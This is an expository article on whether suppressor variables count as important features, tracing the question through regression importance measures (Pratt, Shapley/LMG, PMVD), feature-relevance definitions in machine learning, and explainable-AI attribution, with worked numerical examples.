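# Whether a suppressor variable needed for accurate prediction counts as important

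## What a suppressor variable is and why its importance is disputed

A suppressor variable is a feature that improves prediction of a target even though, in the pure case, it is statistically independent of the target. The target, written Y, is the quantity a model learns to predict, and the features are the measurements that go into the model. A suppressor helps because it contains information about the noise in another feature, and a model that has both can remove that noise. Psychologists and statisticians have studied the effect since 1941, but Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that their definitions partly contradict each other.

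Researchers disagree about whether such a feature is important. On the necessity view, a feature is important if the best prediction gets worse without it. On the dependence view, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The disagreement has practical consequences in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which develops methods for making machine-learning models understandable to people. Its most common tool is feature attribution, which scores each input feature's importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that uses age, earlier illnesses and other characteristics to predict whether patients in critical care will die. A global attribution method gives age one score for the whole network, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

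Attribution is narrower than explanation, which can also take the form of rules, examples or counterfactual cases. It also differs from a causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that split a single prediction into contributions from each feature, warns against confusing the two because most attribution methods compute associations, which have a causal meaning only under assumptions that authors rarely state and that rarely hold for the data.

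### A discrete example

Suppression can occur in a very simple example. Let Y be the target and N a source of noise, independent of each other and each equal to −1 or +1 with equal chance. A model receives two features, X1 = Y + N and X2 = N. This gives four equally likely cases.

| Y | N | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

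A classifier that has only X1 is right whenever X1 is 2 or −2, because each of those values occurs with a single value of Y. When X1 is 0, which is half of the time, Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the classifier can only guess, so its overall accuracy is ½ + ½ × ½, or 75%. A classifier that has only X2 is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. A classifier that has both features can compute X1 − X2, which equals Y in every row, so its accuracy is 100%.

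These are the accuracies of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error on the given features. They depend only on the distribution of the data, so more training or a larger network cannot raise the 75%. Any rule that reaches 100% has to give different answers in the second and third rows of the table, where only X2 differs, so its reliance on X2 is not a result of poor fitting.

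Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the same arithmetic in a brain recording. One channel picks up the brain signal of interest and a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, while another picks up only the distractor. The best linear classifier subtracts the second channel from the first. It does this by multiplying the channels by weights of 1 and −1 and adding the results, so the weights are equal in size even though only the first channel contains the signal.

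X1 and X2 differ in which kinds of statistical dependence they have with the target, Y. A feature has marginal dependence with the target if the two are associated when no other feature is taken into account, and conditional dependence if they are associated once the values of other features are known. In the table, X2 has no marginal dependence with Y, because Y is +1 once and −1 once among the rows where X2 is +1, and the same holds where X2 is −1. But X2 does have conditional dependence with Y, because when X1 is 0, Y always has the opposite sign to X2.

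The reverse also occurs, when a feature has marginal dependence with the target but no conditional dependence. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a target that exactly equals one feature, with a second feature that is a slightly noisy copy of the first. The copy predicts the target well on its own but adds nothing once the original is available. Neither kind of dependence therefore implies the other. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing feature importance, treats the choice between them as a central difference among importance methods and notes that conditional association is much harder to estimate than marginal association.

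### A Gaussian example

In real data, a model can seldom remove all the noise. In a second example, which researchers on suppression have analysed repeatedly, some noise remains. The target Y is again −1 or +1 with equal chance. The features are X1 = Y + E1 and X2 = E2, where the noise terms E1 and E2 are jointly normal with mean zero and independent of Y. Haufe and colleagues plot this model in their 2026 paper with noise variances of 0.8 for E1 and 0.5 for E2. Let the correlation c between the noise terms be 0.8.

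For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, the Bayes-optimal classifier is linear, and its weights are proportional to the inverse of Σ times the difference between the class means. Here the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference points along the first feature only. The covariance between the noise terms is 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5, about 0.506, and the determinant of Σ is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.506², or 0.144. Multiplying the inverse matrix by (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.506) divided by 0.144. Only the ratio of the weights matters for classification, so they can be scaled to unit length, which gives about (0.703, −0.711).

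The same result follows from asking how much of the noise in X1 a model can predict from X2. The best prediction of E1 is 0.506/0.5 times X2, or 1.012 × X2. Subtracting it gives

X1 − 1.012 × X2 = Y + remaining noise,

and the remaining noise has variance 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288, down from 0.8. The ratio of −1.012 between the coefficients is the ratio of −0.711 to 0.703.

The classifier predicts +1 when its output is positive and −1 otherwise, so it errs when the noise is large enough to give the output the opposite sign from Y. With X1 alone, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.8, about 0.894, so Y lies 1.118 standard deviations from the boundary and the classifier is right 86.8% of the time. With both features, the standard deviation falls to 0.537, Y lies 1.863 standard deviations from the boundary, and accuracy rises to 96.9%. With X2 alone, accuracy is still 50%.

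Explained variance, the share of the variation in Y that the best linear predictor captures, increases similarly. The variance of X1 must include both signal and noise here, as in the data covariance matrix in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026). Y has variance 1, so X1 has variance 1.8 and explains 1/1.8, or 0.556, of the variance in Y. After the subtraction, the total variance is 1.288 and the share rises to 1/1.288, or 0.776.

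The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the weight on X1 is −c times the standard deviation of E1 divided by that of E2. The suppressor's weight is zero when the noise terms are uncorrelated. It grows without limit as the scale on which X2 records the shared noise shrinks, because the model must multiply X2 by a larger number to match the noise in X1. Part of the suppressor's apparent prominence in this example therefore comes from the units, although no choice of units makes its weight zero. X2 has the larger absolute weight on the raw features, but if an analyst first divides each feature by its standard deviation, the absolute weights become about 0.94 for X1 and 0.50 for X2.

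The optimal model gives X2 a large weight to remove X2's influence from its output. Y and the noise that remains after the subtraction are both independent of X2, so the output is also statistically independent of X2, despite that weight.

### Colliders and confounders

X2 becomes informative only in the company of X1, and a causal diagram explains why. The arrows below run from cause to effect.

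- Suppressor: Y → X1 ← X2
- Confounder: X ← C → Y

The first diagram describes the discrete example, in which Y and the noise recorded in X2 both contribute to X1. A variable with two causes, such as X1, is a collider. Knowing the value of a collider makes its causes statistically dependent. If X1 is 0, for example, a positive X2 implies a negative Y. When the value of X1 is not taken into account, the collider blocks the path between X2 and Y, and the two are independent. In the Gaussian example, a common source of noise acts on both X1 and X2, rather than X2 acting on X1, but the path from X2 to Y still runs through the collider X1. Martin and Haufe define a suppressor as any feature connected to the target by a path containing a collider, even when the feature is also informative by itself. The two views differ most clearly on the pure case, where the feature has no other connection to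 the target.

In the second diagram, an unobserved variable C causes both a feature X and the target Y. This makes X and Y marginally dependent, so X predicts Y by itself although neither affects the other. Chest tubes in X-ray images are a standard example, because a model may detect the tube instead of signs of the disease. The association is real in the training data but may disappear in another hospital, and a model that relies on it would then fail.

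Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained image classifiers under conditions that bring out this difference. They used 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and placed a translucent watermark at a fixed position on some of them. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of each did, so the watermark was independent of the class. A third set had no watermarks. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks trained on the confounded set scored 0.92 on new images watermarked in the same proportions, but 0.79 on balanced images and 0.86 on images without watermarks. Networks trained on the balanced set scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on all three.

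A balanced watermark could act as a suppressor, since patches that show it over plain background would help a network subtract it from the animal underneath. On balanced test images, networks trained with balanced watermarks scored 0.886, against 0.871 for those that had never seen one. This is only weak evidence of suppression, because the gain is small and a network that had learned to ignore the watermarked region might show it too. The collapse of the confounded networks is much clearer, and it shows why someone checking a model would want to know whether a highlighted feature is a suppressor or a confounder.

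Suppressor variables can occur in ordinary medical data. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so age is a suppressor: a model predicts the disease better if it compares each patient's reading with what is normal for their age. Sex is also a suppressor when a disease is equally common in men and women but the normal level of the blood marker used to predict it differs between them.

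Martin and Haufe give a numerical example in which a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their model, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. A reading of 129 is exactly midway between the average for healthy patients, 109, and the average for diabetics, 149, so by itself it leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%. Although intake is unrelated to diabetes in this model, knowing it changes that probability greatly. If the patient ate very little, an intake of 10, the expected reading is 89 for a healthy patient and 129 for a diabetic, and the probability rises to 99.8%. If the intake was 110, the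 expected reading for a healthy patient is 129, and the probability drops below 0.01%.

### The two conditionals

Stated as conditionals, the two views are these:

- Necessity view: if the best prediction needs a feature, the feature is important.
- Dependence view: if a feature is important, it is associated with the target.

On the necessity view, a feature is important if the best prediction needs it, and on the dependence view, a feature is important only if it is associated with the target. Together these imply that every feature the best prediction needs is associated with the target. A pure suppressor is a counterexample, as X2 shows in the Gaussian example: it is independent of Y by construction, yet removing it lowers accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%. Anyone who accepts the example has to reject one of the views or hold that "important" means something different in each.

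The necessity view has a long history and several recent formulations. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) defines important features as those whose absence degrades the model's performance. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, turn the idea into what they call a minimal axiom: a feature's importance is zero if and only if the feature is independent of the target given all the other features. One measure they analyse is the loss of explained variance when a feature is missing. In the linear example above, that loss for X2 is 0.776 − 0.556, or about 0.22. The axiom is stronger than the necessity conditional because it also assigns zero importance to the noisy copy in the example from Ewald and colleagues, which predicts the target well but adds no information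 beyond the original.

Haufe and colleagues, by contrast, require an attribution method to give importance only to features that are associated with the target, a condition they call the statistical association property (SAP). This condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it does not specify what score the noisy copy should get. Their reason for requiring it is how people use attributions. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that older patients are at greater risk, or reject a sound model because age is known to have no connection with the disease. Both would be mistakes if the model uses age only to correct blood pressure.

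The word "use" is ambiguous in the same way as "important", so the dispute isn't settled by replying that the score describes the model and the model does use age. Suppose X1 is 0 in the discrete example. Changing X2 from −1 to +1 then changes the optimal prediction from +1 to −1, and in that sense the model uses X2. Across all cases, however, the prediction equals Y and is independent of X2, so someone who knew only X2 could not guess the model's output better than chance. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example, in which the optimal model removes the suppressor completely, to question what it means to say that a model bases its decision on a feature.

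There is good reason to think that "important" has two meanings. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers, who may ask which of them are associated with a disease and also whether measuring a given one is strictly necessary for the best prediction. A pure suppressor is not associated with the disease, but measuring it is necessary for the best prediction. Ewald and colleagues observe that no single importance score can reveal more than one type of association. Writers on both sides of the dispute also allow for more than one notion of importance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call importance inherently subjective, and Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, depending on what information people need.

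Separating the meanings of "important" removes the contradiction but does not settle which meaning suits a given purpose. Both camps, for example, say theirs suits scientific discovery. Reyero Lobo and colleagues take discovery to mean finding the smallest set of features that makes all the others superfluous for predicting the target, and a suppressor belongs to that set. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method that highlights features with no association to the target cannot reliably support discoveries about it.

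## 1941 to the 2000s: suppressors in test construction and regression

The psychologist Paul Horst named suppressors in 1941, while studying how to predict people's performance from test scores. Test builders usually keep the tests that correlate with the performance they want to predict and discard the rest. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (Tzelgov and Henik, 1991), Horst noticed that a test uncorrelated with that performance can still improve prediction if it correlates with other tests. For example, a reading test might not predict how well trainees repair engines, but it could correct scores on a written test of mechanical skill, where slow readers score lower than their skill warrants.

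Horst divided predictors (features) into two sets. Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, report that Horst's prediction variables correlated appreciably with the target, while his suppression variables correlated negligibly with the target but substantially with the other predictors. With both sets in the model, Horst wrote, "we should be able to suppress the irrelevant components of the prediction variables". He expected the prediction variables to generally receive positive weights and the suppression variables negative ones. The economist Horst Mendershausen had called similar variables "clearing variates" in 1939, but Paul Horst's term lasted.

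*Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) restates Horst's definition as three conditions: the variable is uncorrelated with the target, is correlated with the other predictor, and increases the explained variance. X2 in the Gaussian example meets all three conditions, and its correlation is 0 with Y and 0.533 with X1.

Pandey and Elliott warn that researchers still lose suppressors by screening predictors one at a time. They cite a study by Walker (2003) of administrators' salaries at private educational institutions, where level of education had a correlation of only 0.014 with salary, so screening by correlation would have removed it. Adding it to the other predictors raised the explained variance from 0.22 to 0.36.

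### Classical, negative and reciprocal suppression

Later authors found that a predictor can remove noise from another even when it also correlates with the target. Researchers now distinguish three main patterns:

- Classical suppression is Horst's case, in which the suppressor has no correlation with the target.
- Negative suppression, which Lubin described in 1957, occurs when a predictor correlates positively with the target and with another predictor but receives a negative weight in the joint model.
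- Reciprocal suppression, which Conger added in 1974, occurs when two predictors both correlate positively with the target but negatively with each other. Each then removes irrelevant variation from the other, and both weights increase.

Pandey and Elliott give an example of reciprocal suppression from a study of aggression among more than 4,000 undergraduates, with shame and guilt as predictors. Including both in the model roughly doubled the size of their weights, from 0.10 to 0.21 for shame and from −0.13 to −0.23 for guilt. Shame and guilt correlated positively with each other but had opposite relations to aggression, so reversing the scale of one produces Conger's pattern.

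To cover all three patterns, Conger defined a suppressor as a variable that increases the regression weight of another predictor. A suppressor is therefore identified by its effect on other predictors, not by its own weight. Velicer (1978) instead proposed testing for suppression by checking whether a predictor adds more explained variance to a model than it explains alone.

These definitions can disagree. Friedman and Wall examined them by holding the correlations of two predictors with the target constant and varying the correlation between the predictors. Let r1 and r2 be the correlations with the target and r12 the correlation between the predictors. If all variables have variance 1, the weights and the explained variance R² are

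β1 = (r1 − r2 × r12) / (1 − r12²)

β2 = (r2 − r1 × r12) / (1 − r12²)

R² = β1 × r1 + β2 × r2.

When r1 is larger than r2 and both are positive, the possible values of r12 fall into four regions. For r1 = 0.5 and r2 = 0.3, the boundaries are at 0, 0.6 and about 0.88. The table shows one value from each region.

| r12 | β1 | β2 | R² | Suppression by Conger's test | Suppression by Velicer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
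| −0.3 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.47 | Yes (reciprocal) | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.27 | No | No |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.17 | 0.26 | Yes (negative) | No |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | −0.79 | 0.37 | Yes (negative) | Yes |

Conger's test compares β1 with 0.5, the first predictor's weight when used alone. With two predictors, Velicer's test is equivalent to checking whether R² exceeds 0.34, the sum of the proportions of variance that each predictor explains alone (0.5² + 0.3²). In the third row, β1 is above 0.5 but R² is below 0.34, so the case counts as suppression only under Conger's test.

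The disagreement disappears for a pure suppressor, where r2 is zero. In that case β1 is r1/(1 − r12²) and R² is r1²/(1 − r12²), and both exceed their single-predictor values whenever r12 is not zero. Martin and Haufe also object that some of the older definitions make sense only for linear models. Shieh (2006), in *Suppression situations in multiple linear regression*, found a practical difficulty, because the conditions for suppression do not fully match those under which the usual significance test for adding a predictor succeeds.

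### Dividing the explained variance

In the Gaussian example, adding X2 raises R² by 0.221 by making X1 a better predictor. Conger's definition does not settle how much of this gain to credit to each variable, and regression users had to decide once they tried to divide R² among predictors. Requests for such a division are common, as Grömping (2007) notes in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, and often come from people who want to know where to intervene.

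If predictors are uncorrelated, the division is simple, because each one's squared correlation with the target is its share and the shares add up to R². With two correlated predictors, R² also contains a term that belongs to both:

R² = β1² + β2² + 2 × β1 × β2 × r12.

In the Gaussian example, the standardized coefficients are 1.042 for X1 and −0.556 for X2. The three terms are therefore about 1.09, 0.31 and −0.62, which add up to 0.78. The mixed term is large and negative, and the suppressor's share depends on how a measure allocates that term.

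Simpler measures avoid the allocation but do not divide R² correctly. Squared correlations give 0.556 to X1 and 0 to X2, which leaves out the gain of 0.221. Darlington's (1968) "usefulness" credits each predictor with the explained variance that the model loses without it. That gives 0.776 to X1 and 0.221 to X2, or 0.997 in total, although the model explains only 0.776. Both figures include the gain, because removing either predictor eliminates it.

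### Pratt's measure

Hoffman (1960) proposed multiplying each predictor's standardized coefficient by its correlation with the target:

Pratt share of predictor j = βj × rj.

The measure is named after Pratt, who justified it axiomatically in 1987. The shares always add up to R². With two predictors, each predictor's share is its own squared term plus half of the mixed term. For X2, half of the mixed term is −0.31, which cancels the squared term of 0.31. X2's share is therefore −0.556 × 0 = 0, and X1 receives the full 1.042 × 0.745 = 0.776.

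Pratt's axioms rely largely on symmetry and on invariance under linear transformations. For instance, relative importance should not change when an analyst rescales a variable or adds a predictor unrelated to the target and to every other predictor. Another axiom concerns m + n predictors that correlate equally with one another and have equal effects on the target. If an analyst sums m of them into one variable and the other n into a second, the importance of the two sums should be in the ratio m to n. Pratt proved that only the product measure satisfies all the axioms.

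Bring (1996) objected that the measure can produce "counterintuitive" results. For example, it gives the pure suppressor X2 no credit, although prediction is worse without it. Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo (1998), in *On Variable Importance in Linear Regression*, replied that the result Bring criticised is a defensible characteristic of an importance measure.

In *On Measuring the Relative Importance of Explanatory Variables in a Logistic Regression*, Thomas, Zhu and colleagues (2008) offer a geometric reason to accept a Pratt share of zero for a pure suppressor. They treat each predictor, multiplied by its coefficient, as an arrow, so that the arrows placed end to end reach the model's fitted values. Each arrow has a part along the direction of the fitted values and a part at right angles to it. The parts at right angles cancel out, and a predictor's Pratt share is proportional to the part along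 the fitted values. A pure suppressor's arrow lies entirely at right angles, so it cancels the sideways part of X1's arrow, which is the noise, but adds no length to the prediction.

This is a coherent reason for giving X2 zero importance, but it depends on defining importance as a direct contribution to the fitted values. Someone who counts the cancellation as a contribution can accept the same geometry and still agree with Bring.

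A more widely accepted objection is that shares can be negative. In the third row of the earlier table, the second predictor has a coefficient of −0.17 and a correlation of 0.3, so its Pratt share is about −0.05. A pure suppressor has a share of zero, which would become negative if its correlation with the outcome were slightly positive and its coefficient stayed negative. Pratt replied that a negative product indicates a situation "too complex for a single measure", not negative importance. Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo showed that large negative values arise only when predictors are strongly correlated. In one of their examples, ridge regression, which shrinks unstable coefficients, changed a value close to −1 into a small positive one.

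### Averaging over all orders of entry

In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed another way to divide R² among the predictors. They add the predictors to the model one at a time, record how much each increases R², and average each predictor's gain over every possible order. Analysts call the result LMG, after their initials. The Gaussian example has only two possible orders.

| Order of entry | Gain from X1 | Gain from X2 |
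|---|---|---|
| X1, then X2 | 0.556 | 0.221 |
| X2, then X1 | 0.776 | 0 |
| Average | 0.666 | 0.110 |

In general, let p be the number of predictors and S a set of predictors that does not contain j. Many orders place the same set S before j, so the average can be written as a sum over sets:

LMG share of j = sum over S of |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [R²(S with j) − R²(S)].

Here |S| is the number of predictors in S, and R²(S) is the variance they explain together. Grouping the orders saves much computation, because ten predictors have 3,628,800 orders but only 512 different sets can come before any one of them.

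This formula is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Here the players are the predictors and the proceeds are their joint R². Several researchers reinvented the measure before Stufken pointed out the connection in 1992, and researchers in explainable AI later applied the same formula to single predictions.

For two predictors, the Shapley average differs from Pratt's measure by a single transfer. Grömping derives a formula in which each predictor gets its squared term and half of the mixed term, as with Pratt, and the predictor with the larger squared coefficient then gives part of its share to the other. The amount is

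½ × (β1² − β2²) × r12².

In the Gaussian example, this comes to ½ × 0.776 × 0.284, or 0.110, which is the suppressor's entire share. The transfer moves credit between any two correlated predictors with unequal coefficients and was not designed to reward suppressors. Grömping defends it as a precaution against uncertainty about how the predictors influence one another.

Researchers have also looked for approximations that take less computation. One group of methods replaces the correlated predictors with the closest set of uncorrelated variables, divides R² among those, and assigns the shares back to the original predictors. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (2025) tests such measures in simulations. The best-known version, Johnson's relative weights, equals the Shapley average when there are two predictors, so it also gives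 X2 a share of 0.110.

### Inclusion and exclusion

Feldman (2005) tried to settle the choice by setting conditions that any division must meet. The shares should add up to R² and none should be negative. The other two conditions concern coefficients in the full model:

- Inclusion: a predictor with a non-zero coefficient receives a non-zero share.
- Exclusion: a predictor with a zero coefficient receives a share of zero.

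Feldman's inclusion condition is the necessity view applied to regression, since removing a predictor with a non-zero coefficient makes the best linear prediction worse. For jointly normal variables, his inclusion and exclusion conditions together are equivalent to the minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues. None of Feldman's conditions corresponds to the dependence view.

Pratt's measure satisfies exclusion but not inclusion. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, notes that inclusion fails for a predictor with a nonzero coefficient but zero correlation with the target, which is a pure suppressor. The Shapley average satisfies inclusion but not exclusion. Feldman therefore designed a weighted average, the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), that satisfies all four conditions. Its weights depend on the data and are larger for orders in which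 strong predictors come first. In the Gaussian example, the order that begins with X1 gets 78% of the weight, so the suppressor's share is 0.78 × 0.221, or 0.172.

The next table compares the measures on the suppressor and on Ewald and colleagues' noisy copy of a perfect predictor. The copy here has a correlation of 0.9 with the original.

| Measure | Suppressor | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0 | 0.81 |
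| Loss when removed | 0.221 | 0 |
| Pratt | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley average (LMG) | 0.110 | 0.405 |
| PMVD | 0.172 | 0 |

A variable gets a non-zero share under Pratt's measure only if both its correlation with the target and its regression coefficient are non-zero, whereas either is enough under the Shapley average. A non-zero Pratt share therefore guarantees an association with the target, which Haufe and colleagues decades later called the statistical association property.

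Two measures that treat suppressors differently may still give similar results on real data. Grömping compared the measures using data on fertility in 182 Swiss provinces, with five predictors including education and army examination results. Pratt's measure and PMVD gave similar shares, including a large one for education, while the Shapley average gave education a smaller share and the examination results a larger one.

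Grömping's main disagreement with Feldman is over exclusion, the requirement that a variable with a coefficient of zero receive a share of zero. If X1 influences Y only through X2 and X3, its coefficient is zero once those two are in the model, but changing X1 would still change Y. A share of zero would hide this. If X2 influences X1 instead, and X1 has no effect on Y, a share of zero is reasonable. Both causal structures can produce the same regression model, so one cannot tell from the coefficients which is correct. Grömping therefore argues that exclusion is reasonable for prediction but not for causal questions when the causal structure is unknown.

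Someone who rejects exclusion on causal grounds has equal reason to doubt inclusion, although Grömping does not make this argument. In the suppressor's causal diagram, X2 has no effect on Y. Its non-zero coefficient shows that it helps predict Y but gives no reason to expect that changing X2 would change Y.

Grömping conjectured in 2007 that any non-trivial measure whose shares are non-negative and add up to R² satisfies inclusion. If that were true, a division of R² could give a pure suppressor zero only by allowing negative shares elsewhere. The conjecture seems too strong, because dividing R² in proportion to each predictor's squared correlation with the outcome gives non-negative shares with the right total, yet gives the pure suppressor X2 zero. That rule is flawed, though, because the total for one group of predictors can change with the correlations inside another, unrelated group.

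Grömping's 2015 review said that Pratt's axioms did not solve the problem of measuring importance. Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018) replied with *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms*. Grömping predicted that researchers would never agree on a single way to divide importance among correlated predictors, and recommended choosing a measure to suit the purpose. Measures that condition on the other predictors are better for finding a small set that predicts well, while measures closer to each predictor's own association with the target are better for explanation.

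## From the 1990s: the argument that a feature the best classifier needs is important

In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers faced a similar problem in deciding which features a learning program should ignore. Programs of the time often did worse when given features they did not need. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, describe an artificial problem with six features, only three of which matter. When the program C4.5 learned a decision tree from all six, five of the tree's 15 decision points tested irrelevant features, and its error rate was 24.3%. With only the three relevant features, the error rate fell to 11.1%.

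Choosing features automatically requires a definition of relevance, and the obvious candidate is marginal dependence. Gennari and colleagues had written in 1989 that features are relevant if their values "vary systematically with category membership". In symbols, feature Xi is relevant if, for some value x of the feature and some value y of the target,

P(Y = y | Xi = x) ≠ P(Y = y).

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, rejected this definition because it fails for targets such as the exclusive or.

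### The exclusive or

The exclusive or (XOR) of two binary values is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, and let the target be Y = X1 XOR X2.

| X1 | X2 | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is 1 in two of the four rows, and in one of the two rows for each value of X1 and each value of X2. Y is therefore marginally independent of each feature, and a classifier that has only one of them is right 50% of the time. A classifier that has both is always right because together they determine Y, yet the marginal definition counts both as irrelevant.

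In the discrete suppressor example, X1 alone gave 75% accuracy, whereas here neither feature alone helps predict Y. But in both cases, X2 is independent of Y and still necessary for perfect prediction.

XOR can be a case of suppression, depending on what causes what. Each column of the table is the XOR of the other two, so the table fits two different causal situations. In one, Y is the state of a lamp, X1 and X2 are wall switches, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. In the other, Y is a secret bit, X2 is a random key, and X1 is the encrypted bit, Y XOR X2. Here the encrypted bit is a collider, and the key is a suppressor in Martin and Haufe's sense. Changing the key would change the encrypted bit but not the secret, although nobody can read the secret without the key. The probabilities are the same in both situations, so a definition of relevance that uses only probabilities gives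 the same result for the key and the switch.

### Strong and weak relevance

John and colleagues extended the XOR problem to five binary features and used it to test four definitions of relevance. X4 is always the opposite of X2, X5 is always the opposite of X3, and Y is still X1 XOR X2. A classifier needs X1 and one of X2 or X4. X3 and X5 are useless. None of the four definitions gives this grouping.

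| A feature is relevant if ... | Relevant features |
|---|---|
| it appears in every logical formula for the target | X1 |
| it is associated with the target | None |
| it is associated with the target and the other features taken jointly | All five |
| it is associated with the target once all other features are known | X1 |

They concluded that relevance has two degrees:

- A feature Xi is strongly relevant if P(Y | Xi, all other features) differs from P(Y | all other features) for some values.
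- A feature Xi is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but P(Y | Xi, S) differs from P(Y | S) for some subset S of the other features and some values.

A feature that meets neither condition is irrelevant. In the example, X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because each matters only when the other is missing, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant.

Three years later, Kohavi and John defined both degrees of relevance in terms of the Bayes-optimal classifier. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes that classifier perform worse. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adding it to some subset of the other features improves the Bayes-optimal classifier for that subset.

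A pure suppressor such as X2 in the discrete and Gaussian examples is strongly relevant. The noisy copy described by Ewald and colleagues is only weakly relevant, although it predicts the target well by itself. A ranking by marginal association would place the noisy copy above the suppressor. For jointly normal variables, strong relevance is equivalent to a non-zero regression coefficient, which is the condition in Feldman's inclusion axiom.

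Two of the experiments by John and colleagues show that a marginal test can go wrong in both directions. In the first, a decision-tree program had to predict the parity of five bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd, and it also received five random bits. No single bit carries any information about parity. After training on 100 cases, the program got 50% of the test cases wrong, no better than guessing. When the researchers started from all ten features and removed the unhelpful ones step by step, the error fell to 0%.

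In the second experiment, four features determined the target, and the program also received a feature that matched the target 75% of the time. This feature was strongly related to the target on its own but added nothing to the other four. The program placed it at the root of its tree and had an error rate of 18.8%. The same removal procedure again reduced the error to 0%. Both problems were artificial. On the real datasets, selecting features mainly produced smaller trees and did not change accuracy significantly.

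Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, ask whether a variable that is useless by itself can be useful with others. Their first illustration has the same structure as the Gaussian example. Their second places four clusters at the corners of a square and labels them by XOR, so the two variables separate the classes together but are useless alone. Screening variables by their individual scores would discard the suppressor in the first case and both variables in the second.

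Guyon and Elisseeff still see good reasons to rank variables individually. Gene studies at the time had 6,000 to 60,000 variables and often fewer than 100 patients. A search through combinations of variables can easily find some that fit by chance, and individual ranking is less prone to this. Biologists looking for drug targets also commonly use individual ranking to find genes that distinguish healthy from sick patients.

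Peña and Nilsson nevertheless proved, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, that the scores of individual features guarantee very little about combinations. Adding a feature can never raise the lowest achievable error, but any ranking of feature subsets by that error can occur if it respects this constraint. The two features that predict worst alone may therefore form the best pair, and only a search through all pairs is certain to find it.

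### The necessity argument

The definitions based on the Bayes-optimal classifier suggest an argument for giving suppressors importance. Researchers mostly leave it implicit in their definitions instead of applying it to suppressors by name, but it has three steps:

1. An account of a prediction problem should say which features good prediction rests on.
2. Without the suppressor, the best achievable prediction is worse.
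3. A score of zero for the suppressor therefore misdescribes the problem, because it suggests that leaving the feature out costs nothing.

The second step is a mathematical fact about the examples. The table shows what the best predictor loses without X2 in the Gaussian example.

| Measure | With X1 and X2 | With X1 only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.9% | 86.8% | 10.1 points |
| AUROC | 0.996 | 0.943 | 0.053 |
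| Explained variance, best linear predictor | 0.776 | 0.556 | 0.221 |
| Explained variance, best predictor of any form | 0.906 | 0.622 | 0.284 |

The last two rows differ because Y is always −1 or +1, and a curve that levels off near those values fits better than a straight line. Prediction is much worse without the suppressor on every measure. The best classifier is wrong in 3.1% of cases with it and 13.2% without it.

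The third step is weaker because it assumes that people take a score of zero to mean the feature can be dropped. Pratt's measure gives X2 a zero share of the variance explained by a model that includes X2, so the zero doesn't imply that X2 can be dropped. The argument does show that anyone who uses importance scores to decide which features to keep needs a measure that gives the suppressor a nonzero score, but not that every quantity called importance must do so.

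The first step doesn't specify what counts as good prediction or which classifier has to achieve it. Kohavi and John give the example of a feature that always equals 1. This feature carries no information, alone or in combination with others, but a linear classifier that predicts one class whenever its weighted sum exceeds zero, with no adjustable threshold, may need it to shift the boundary. If a feature were important whenever a limited classifier needed it, a constant could be important.

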